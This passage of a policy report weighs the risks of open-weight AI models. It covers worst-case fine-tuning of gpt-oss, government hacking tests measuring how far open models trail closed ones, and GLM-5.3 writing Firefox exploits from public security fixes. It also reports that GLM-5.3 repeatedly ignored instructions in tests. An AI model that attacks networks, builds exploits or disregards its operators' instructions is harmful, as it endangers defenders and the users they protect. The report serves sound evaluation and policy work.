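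Publishing weights therefore adds more risk relative to Claude than to Grok. Among the closed services that can do the job, a criminal will look for the one with the weakest safeguards, so that service is the right baseline, at least until its developer strengthens them.

### Small additions

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, object that successive releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks acceptable. Suppose developers publish ten models, and each adds 5% to the risk left by the last:

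1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

The risk has risen by 63%, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model added only 5%.

Defenders of the framework can answer that the baseline need not move. A regulator could measure every release against the risk in, say, January 2026 and set a limit of 50% above that. The eighth release would bring the total increase to 48% and the ninth to 55%, so the regulator would block the ninth. Its developer would complain, with some justification, that its model was no worse than the first, but governments enforce fishing quotas despite the same problem.

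They can also answer that risk falls as defences improve, which is why the framework includes a question about defences. If defenders cut the risk by 4% after each release, the ten releases would raise it by about 8% instead of 63%. But someone has to build those defences, and Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against AI.

A third answer is that most releases add little risk because anyone can already download an equally capable model. Even releasing a model that leads the field may only make the harm happen sooner. Suppose a new model would allow 10 extra crimes a month, and a rival will publish an equally good one in two months. By that reasoning, the release causes 20 extra crimes, not all the crimes that people ever commit with the model. But the rival can reason in the same way, and then both publish.

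The fixed baseline is the best of these answers, but it requires someone to keep count across companies and countries, and no regulator does that now.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might, and then tested its dangerous skills in both fields. The biology version could browse the web, and the hacking version trained on capture-the-flag challenges.

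The altered version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the "High" level at which the company requires safeguards before release. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little harm.

On one test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, according to Zhang. DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test could show little further improvement.

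OpenAI was judging its own product, but it was right to test what others could turn the model into. It probably had more skill and computing power for the job than almost any criminal group.

Both comparisons depended on the models of the time. The conclusion still holds for gpt-oss, and has more support now that people can download much stronger models, but it doesn't extend to those models. In February 2026, Zhang notes, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. SaferAI later judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind models newer than Opus 4.6 in both hacking and biology. A developer that publishes a leading open-weight model today therefore can't reassure people by pointing to a stronger closed model that is safely below the danger level.

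Bengio and colleagues describe a weakness in comparing a model with other open-weight models. Every strong release raises the baseline, so the next one looks harmless by comparison.

Few developers have done anything comparable. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It judged each family against four criteria for "proportional evaluation", meaning testing that takes account of the particular risks of publishing weights. Most evaluation methods were designed for closed models and leave those risks out. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

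Testing only the published version of a model is a poor basis for claims about marginal risk, because it doesn't show the developer what a skilled group could make from the weights. The developer therefore has no sound figure for the fourth step of the framework.

### Hacking tests by the UK institute

How much risk an open-weight model adds also depends on how far it trails closed models. This capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of this lag for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose as likely leaders among open-weight models.

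The institute first tested the models on 70 short tasks that each require particular skills, such as finding flaws in software or breaking weak encryption. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest 8 call for more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

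The second test was the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that the institute had also given Mythos Preview. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking even at its release.

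From these results, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The open-weight models were also cheaper:

| Model | Cost of one run on the simulated network |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about $1.19 |

An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 70 attempts would be 76% (1 − 0.98^70). Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to get stuck in the same place, and a defended network would probably notice the first few. But someone who attacks thousands of small businesses doesn't need any particular attack to work, so price could matter more to them than a few months'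 difference in the model's skill.

The study has several limits, most of which AISI states itself. AISI didn't try hard to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the results probably understate their abilities slightly. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model stalls, the test can't show whether it lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long job. The network test, like the Mythos Preview test, had no defenders. The cost figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies. The results cover only hacking, so they don't measure the lag in biology.

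### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested Kimi K3 together. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out in late July, a few days before the weights were due to be published. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models completed it in six or seven.

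Kimi K3 was much weaker at ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks based on real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. It scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it never managed to run the attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious result. The leading closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

UK AISI and CAISI don't convert these results into months. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps on the same network in earlier tests, so by that one measure a July model had reached the level of a February one, a lag of about five months. The gap looks much wider on ExploitBench. The assessment was preliminary and used few tests. The testers also switched off the closed models' safeguards, so it compares the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

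A month later Z.AI published GLM-5.3. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. In separate tests it repeatedly ignored instructions, which should also worry defenders who want to use it.

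### Why estimates of the lag differ

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind frontier models at hacking (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In December, Raschka found a lag of about three months on general benchmarks. The estimates can both be right because they cover different tasks.

Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored as well. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 64 days before Kimi's weights did on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. Raschka also gives lags at release of 71 days for the largest Llama 3.1, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

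Epoch AI's figure also depends on the starting date. Barry measured GLM-5.3, whose weights were due in late August, and the article appeared on 16 October, so the choice of date changes the lag by about seven weeks.

The two estimates also concern different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's article, and it might not have shortened the lag on hacking much. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A model can therefore be close to the frontier in general but further behind in a dangerous skill because its developer chose to limit that skill. Someone with the weights might train the skill back in, but that would take additional work.

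Closed models also improved unusually fast at hacking in 2026. AISI describes the gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, as some of the largest it has seen. After a gain like that, the lag grows every month until an open-weight model reaches the same level. The measured lag also depends on whether an index includes models available only to approved organisations, as Mythos Preview was. Raschka's index excludes them, which makes the lag shorter.

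Epoch AI's figures suggest that how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on the subject. Epoch AI put the average general lag since January 2026 at four months, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its collection *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about three months for October 2025, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But open-weight models aren't always further behind on hacking than they are overall. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that on hacking this model matched a closed model from February, but overall it matched only one from December.

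The measured lag of open models can depend more on the choice of test than on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. This is probably because some developers prepare their models for the well-known tests, intentionally or not. Public benchmarks may therefore understate the lag.

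| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking, models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General benchmarks, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
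| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by about 5.7 months, which is in the middle of this range. It also found that the hacking tasks leading models can complete had been doubling in length every 5.7 months since 2024. If both figures are right, open-weight models can handle hacking tasks about half as long as closed models can.

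That conversion casts doubt on whether the gap has really narrowed. With the UK institute's own doubling times for task length (8 months in its 2025 estimate and 4.7 in its 2026 one), its two estimates of the lag translate roughly as follows:

2025: 2^(6/8) to 2^(10/8), so closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long

2026: 2^(4/4.7) to 2^(7/4.7), so closed models could handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long

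The lag, measured in months, fell by about a third, but the difference in ability may not have fallen at all. The lag in months matters more to a defender waiting for today's closed capabilities to become downloadable, while the difference in ability matters more to someone comparing what attackers and defenders can do on a given day.

### Using the time

AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, because defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic planned the launch of Mythos Preview around this idea, giving the model only to trusted defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues think has similar strengths, came out less than five months later.

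Users are protected from a flaw only after someone has written a fix and they have installed it. If the lag is 120 days, and defenders take 30 days to find a flaw, 45 to fix it and 60 to get the fix onto everyone's machines, they finish 15 days too late. A better model might find the flaw in a week, saving 23 days. Saving 23 days on installation would help just as much, but no AI company controls how quickly users install fixes.

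A fix can even help attackers, because its code shows where the flaw was. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. If a user just opened a web page, the attacker could read files on the computer and steal saved passwords. A large search for vulnerabilities leads to more fixes and therefore more clues for attackers, so it does the most good when software makers publish each fix and ship the update at nearly the same time.

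Small organisations need defences that work even when nobody knows about the flaw. Bengio and colleagues list several, including a second login step, networks divided into sections so that an intruder can't move freely, and offline backups. All of these predate AI. The 32-step test starts with the attacker already inside the network, where dividing it up would help most. But a hospital that plans its spending a year ahead may not manage any of this within a lag of four to seven months, so it would do better to start before anyone announces a dangerous model.

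Restricting models can't keep AI attack capabilities from attackers for long, but a delay of several months is useful if somebody fixes important software in the meantime. Tom Uren disagrees and thinks restriction has become pointless. He wrote *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* after the cybersecurity agencies of the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster AI attacks. He reads their warning as an admission that governments can no longer keep these capabilities from attackers.

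Preparing for biological threats takes longer. Governments can screen orders for dangerous DNA, build systems that detect outbreaks early and stockpile vaccines, but some of these measures take years. A lag of a few months would be little help to a country that had not already started. The length of the lag in biology also cannot be inferred from the hacking estimates.

If someone stole and shared the weights of a leading closed model, the lag would fall to zero, leaving no time to prepare, and attackers would have the model without its developer's safeguards. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they warned that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Some of the needed improvements, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years, much longer than any of the measured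 lags.

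## Can small or specialised models do serious harm?

Open-weight models trail the frontier by months. That delay matters to a hospital defending its network, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants to make a fake nude photograph of a classmate, because models good enough for that have been free to download since 2022.

Some harms require a highly capable model because the attacker has to beat skilled opponents or solve a problem few people can. Others need only passable output that is cheap, private and unmonitored. Once a model can produce a convincing photograph or an email that passes as a bank's, a better model adds little. A harmful system may not even need a model, since Robodebt's central calculation divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

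Stability AI's first Stable Diffusion models, which turn a written description into an image, show how small a harmful model can be. They have about a billion weights. Their documentation gives a training time of 150,000 hours on a Nvidia chip that can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. If the chips averaged 30% of that speed, the total was:

150,000 × 3,600 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^22 operations

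That is half the European Commission's usual threshold for counting a model as general-purpose, and less than a seven-hundredth of what Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1. Yet *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as the main early tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent.

### Sexual images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and gets it removed. In the first half of 2026, it assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as criminal, 40% more than in the whole of 2025 (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512 and reports that girls appeared in 98% of the new images for which the IWF recorded age and sex.

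IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 images and videos across 2024 and 2025, including 8,029 from 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, nearly all of them still images. The number of images therefore fell by about a third in 2025, while videos rose from 13 to 3,443. The 2026 increase in images follows a low year, although analysts found almost as many images in six months as in all of 2024.

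Several open-weight video models came out in 2025, and the IWF thinks offenders may have switched from images to video as a result. Its analysts noticed this but don't record it. The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, and they miss material that stays on private devices.

Offenders mostly use downloadable models, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), which calls open-source systems their "tool of choice". The evidence comes from analysts who monitor offenders' forums, some of which ban members for using cloud services because offenders fear being identified. This is good evidence about the people on those forums, but weaker evidence about a teenager who finds a "nudify" app through an advertisement and doesn't know what model it runs on.

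AI-generated abuse images can have real victims, because offenders alter photographs of children they know, child actors and survivors whose abuse ended years ago. IWF analysts can often tell that an image is synthetic only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never happened. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that American adults correctly identified AI-generated images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, compared with 71% for early Midjourney models.

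Children are also reporting more fakes of themselves. Report Remove, a British service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down, received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may come from ordinary editing software, as CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out.

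### Sexual images of adults

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted downloadable models made to depict particular people. It found 34,439 tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Most were small add-on files that adjust a general image model to reproduce one person's appearance. Making one takes a modest set of photographs, a consumer-grade computer and very little time. In a closer check of about 2,000 such models, 96% depicted women. The people tagged as celebrities included one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

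All of these tools are open-weight, because the researchers looked only at downloadable files. It is harder to know what people did with them, since Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any images and inferred sexual purposes from names, tags and descriptions. About 14.5% of the celebrity models were tagged "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but creators had a reason to avoid explicit labels because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people.

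Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Users then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

Kamachee and colleagues counted search results for ten popular families of open-weight video models. Alibaba's Wan models accounted for 40% of the results on three sexual Reddit forums, compared with 16% on three ordinary ones. These counts are a rough measure, because they include legal pornography of people who don't exist. Alibaba's technical report has one sentence about filtering sexual material out of the training data. None of the ten developers reported testing what its model could do after being fine-tuned to produce sexual content.

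Filtering can work better than that. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1 on largely unfiltered internet images, filtered out adult content for version 2, and then apparently relaxed the filter for its next model, SDXL. Kamachee and colleagues counted the modified versions on Civitai:

| Model | Versions tagged as sexual | Sexual versions for each non-sexual one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 37,075 | 0.49 |
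| Stable Diffusion 2 | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

The fall from 37,075 to 186 sexual versions exaggerates the filter's direct effect, because people also lost interest in using version 2 for other purposes. The ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual versions of the first model and 930 of the second. The ratio of sexual to non-sexual versions is a fairer measure, and it fell by more than half. Some users said they had abandoned version 2 because it couldn't produce sexual images, while others complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists' styles. The filtered model was a commercial disappointment, which may discourage other developers from using a filter.

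Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that safeguards on new models are pointless because older models without them are already on thousands of computers, and the IWF's figures support their view. Unfiltered image models had been available for more than two years when the IWF found only 13 AI-generated videos in a year. The thousands of videos came after better video models were released, so safeguards on those models could have made a difference.

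### Grok's images

The largest known burst of sexual deepfakes came from a closed tool. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in real photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

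The figure for children implies about 100 such images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by roughly 20% either way. Judgements about what counts as sexualised probably affect it more. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports a separate *New York Times* estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud collected about 20,000 of Grok's images from a slightly earlier period and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

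Even the lower estimate is far larger than the IWF's totals, although the IWF counts only images of children that it has found and judged criminal under British law. Researchers could measure Grok's output because Grok posted it publicly, but nobody can randomly sample the images people make on their own computers. These figures therefore can't show whether open-weight or closed tools produce more.

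X restricted the feature on 14 January, although Grok's separate app reportedly continued to undress people in images. xAI could have prevented the abuse because it controlled access to the model, but it acted late and incompletely. The EU's ban on systems that generate intimate images is a response to this kind of abuse.

### Scams, spam and cloned voices

Bengio and colleagues found many documented cases of criminals using AI for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or serious they are. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, 54% of participants clicked a link in personalised phishing emails that AI had researched and written. The click rate was the same for emails written by human experts, and 12% for ordinary spam. The researchers used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models that are now far from the frontier. The study had only 101 participants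 split between four groups, too few to rank AI against the experts, but the difference from ordinary spam is too large to be chance.

The email security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam it detected in April 2025, but only 14% of emails in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. To train their detector, they assumed that people had written all the spam sent before ChatGPT's release. The detector can suggest that AI wrote an email, but it can't identify whether the spammer used ChatGPT or a model running on their own laptop.

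Investigators sometimes identify the tool behind a cloned voice. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a fake Joe Biden told them not to vote in the state's primary. An audio-analysis company linked the voice to ElevenLabs, a closed commercial service. The man who made the recording later told reporters that he had used ElevenLabs, and that the job took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. More often, nobody finds out which tool was used. For example, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent fraudsters about $25 million in 2024 after a video call with convincing fakes of colleagues, and public accounts of the case don't identify the software.

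Closed voice services could make cloning harder by requiring proof that the speaker has agreed. When Consumer Reports tested six of them in 2025, four had no meaningful check, and most of those just asked customers to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. For a criminal, a service that only asks for a ticked box differs little from a downloadable voice model, which has no customer accounts.

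### Biological design tools

A biological design tool works with molecules roughly as a language model works with sentences. AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein will fold into from its sequence of building blocks, called amino acids. ProteinMPNN starts with a shape and proposes sequences that should fold into it. Evo 2 works with DNA, and can estimate the effect of a genetic change or generate new sequences. Scientists use such tools to develop drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes.

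These tools can be much smaller than chatbots because they have much less to learn. Proteins are mostly built from 20 amino acids and DNA from four letters, and a protein model doesn't need to know any history, law or programming. ProteinMPNN has about 1.7 million weights, nearly 5,000 times fewer than the laptop version of Llama 3.1. Evo 2 is one of the largest, with 40 billion weights and 9.3 trillion letters of training data. The formula for training computation used earlier gives:

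6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about a seventeenth of the figure for the largest Llama 3.1 model and well below the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

In 2022, scientists at a drug-discovery company reported that a model they had built to find medicines could be made to propose thousands of molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. The predictions could be wrong, and making such a molecule is harder than designing it. Someone would still have to work out how to produce it, obtain ingredients that suppliers and governments watch, and handle the product without being poisoned.

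Reviews since then have been cautious but increasingly worried. In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could help redesign toxins and other fairly simple molecules, but that none could design a new virus from scratch, partly because the necessary data didn't exist. That September, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported using Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. These viruses are harmless to people, and the researchers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Even so, the result narrows the Academies' reassurance about the design of new viruses.

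In September 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading biological tools for their potential for misuse. They put 13 in the most worrying group, 8 of which were fully open. An earlier survey by Epoch AI found safeguards in only about 3% of roughly 370 biological models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that advances in AI's scientific abilities had heightened concern about biological weapons.

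A small biological tool may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a large chatbot that writes marketing copy. The danger is limited because most such tools are useful only to people who know what to ask for and can test the answer. General-purpose agents could reduce the need to know what to ask for by running the tools on a user's behalf. Testing the answer takes laboratory work, which most of the novices in the 2026 trial failed at whether or not they had a chatbot.

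The software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders is another defence, but it needs updating as design tools improve. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could rewrite known dangerous proteins so that this software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

### How capability moves into smaller models

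A small model can learn from a large one through distillation. In the original version, the large "teacher" supplies its probability for every possible next token, and training adjusts the small "student" to reduce this quantity:

loss = −(sum of q_i × log p_i over all tokens i)

Here q_i is the teacher's probability for token i and p_i is the student's. After "the capital of Mongolia is", a teacher might give most of the probability to "Ulaanbaatar" and a little to the older spelling "Ulan Bator". The student learns both names from one example, while ordinary text would have shown it only one of them. Closed services usually return only finished text, so outsiders have to train their students on that. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this.

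Training on a large model's written answers can be enough to give a small model much of its ability. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced by its large R1 model. One of the small models, with 7 billion weights to R1's 671 billion, solved 55.5% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest. R1 solved 79.8%, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of the previous year, solved 9.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at PhD level, the small model scored 49.1% and R1 71.5%. Guessing gives 25%, so the small model kept about half of R1's advantage over guessing, compared with about 70% of its score in mathematics. A small model seems to learn a way of working through problems more easily than a large number of facts.

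Prices show the same trend on a larger scale. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, the full study, puts this at about 47% a quarter since 2023 across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill:

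1 / (1 − 0.47)^4 ≈ 13

Their best-known example is much more extreme than the average. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost about 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. At 13-fold a year, the fall over 18 months would be about 47-fold. Other researchers' estimates also vary widely with the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another. It also cites a study covering several levels of performance, which found annual falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

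A lower price doesn't necessarily mean a smaller model, since better chips, more efficient software and competition also cut prices. The cheap model in the GPQA example, GPT-5.6 Luna, is closed, so OpenAI can still monitor its users. For private use, the important question is what fits on a machine that people own. The memory needed just to hold a model is:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight / 8

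A model with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight, but only 4 gigabytes when compressed to 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two open-weight gpt-oss models, has 21 billion weights and runs on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. Google designed its Gemma 3n models for phones, and the smallest needs about 2 gigabytes.

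Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several general benchmarks. If that still holds, people can now run something close to the best models of late 2025 at home. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from that period, got about a third of the way through the UK institute's 32-step network attack. Small models may be further behind on long tasks like that one than on exam questions. But smaller models will probably soon gain skills that only the largest have today. A size limit would then have to keep falling to cover the same skills, which complicates the case for compute thresholds.

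### What small models usually get wrong

Most small models probably do harmless work, such as suggesting the next word on a phone keyboard, translating a menu or sorting photographs. Their commonest fault is error. OpenAI's tests on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard, show how size affects it when a model can't look anything up:

| Model | Weights | Right | Wrong | No answer |
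|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 7% | 91% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 17% | 78% | 5% |
| o4-mini | Undisclosed | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | Undisclosed | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two gpt-oss models are the best test of size, because OpenAI built them in much the same way. The larger one answered more than twice as many questions correctly. The last two models in the table answered about the same number correctly, but the newer one gave far fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer about half the questions. These are 2025 models and the questions were deliberately hard, so the error rates are a poor guide to everyday use. The results suggest, though, that a developer can make a model with limited knowledge much safer by training it to decline questions it is likely to get wrong.

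A model's size is a poor guide to whether it will refuse a harmful request. OpenAI found that both gpt-oss models refused forbidden requests about as reliably as o4-mini. GLM-5.2, which is far larger than either gpt-oss model, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in SaferAI's test.

How much an error matters depends on what people do with the answer. A model that mistranslates a menu on a phone does little harm, but the same model on a clinic's laptop could give a nurse the wrong dose, worded just as confidently, with no developer monitoring complaints. The clinic would be safer if the software looked up doses in an approved reference and showed the nurse the entry, which even a very small model can do.

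## Which rules apply to which kind of system?

Laws with compute thresholds do not cover small models like the first Stable Diffusion, however much harm people do with them. Systems far below every threshold can still come under laws on credit, hiring or sexual images, some of which date from the 1970s. These laws apply to whoever supplies or uses the system.

### Credit and hiring in the United States

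An American lender that refuses someone a loan has to explain why, whether the decision came from a loan officer, a scorecard or a chatbot. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons or explain how to get them, and a low score doesn't count as a reason. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 also requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the agency that supplied it, so that the applicant can dispute errors.

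With a logistic regression, the lender can find the reasons by comparing the applicant with a typical approved borrower. Suppose that borrower has no missed payments and uses 30% of the available credit. For the applicant with two missed payments and 90% utilisation, the loan model's weights give these additions to the score:

Missed payments: 0.8 × (2 − 0) = 1.6

Credit utilisation: 1.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.9

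The lender would list missed payments first. Boosted trees need a more complex calculation, because the effect of one input depends on the others, and different methods can rank the reasons differently. A chatbot's decisions are even harder to explain, because its stated reasons are unreliable. Regulation B has no exception for complicated models, so a lender that can't work out the real reasons for a decision has a legal problem, however accurate its model is. The regulation also doesn't define AI, so the European dispute over whether logistic regression counts as AI doesn't arise. Federal regulators enforce these rules, and applicants can sue.

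Employers don't have to explain a rejection in the same way. Federal law prohibits discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability, but a rejected applicant has to find the evidence, which is much of the difficulty in *Mobley v. Workday*. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, in credit as well as hiring. Enforcement now depends heavily on private lawsuits like Mobley's.

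New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, was meant to produce some of that evidence. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and give candidates ten business days' notice. The auditor compares selection rates. If a tool advances 200 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the "impact ratio" for women is 30/40 = 0.75. Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can publish 0.75 and keep using the tool. The law also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit wouldn't have tested Mobley's claim about age.

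Few employers seem to comply. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if the tool largely replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city's enforcement department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17. A first fine is at most $500, which is unlikely to worry a large employer.

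Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have gone further by requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It was due to start on 30 June 2026 but will never take effect, because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The replacement, SB 26-189, applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares the new consumer rights to those in the Fair Credit Reporting Act. It also says that the law covers banks and health care, and that developers and deployers can't use contracts to shift responsibility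 for discrimination claims.

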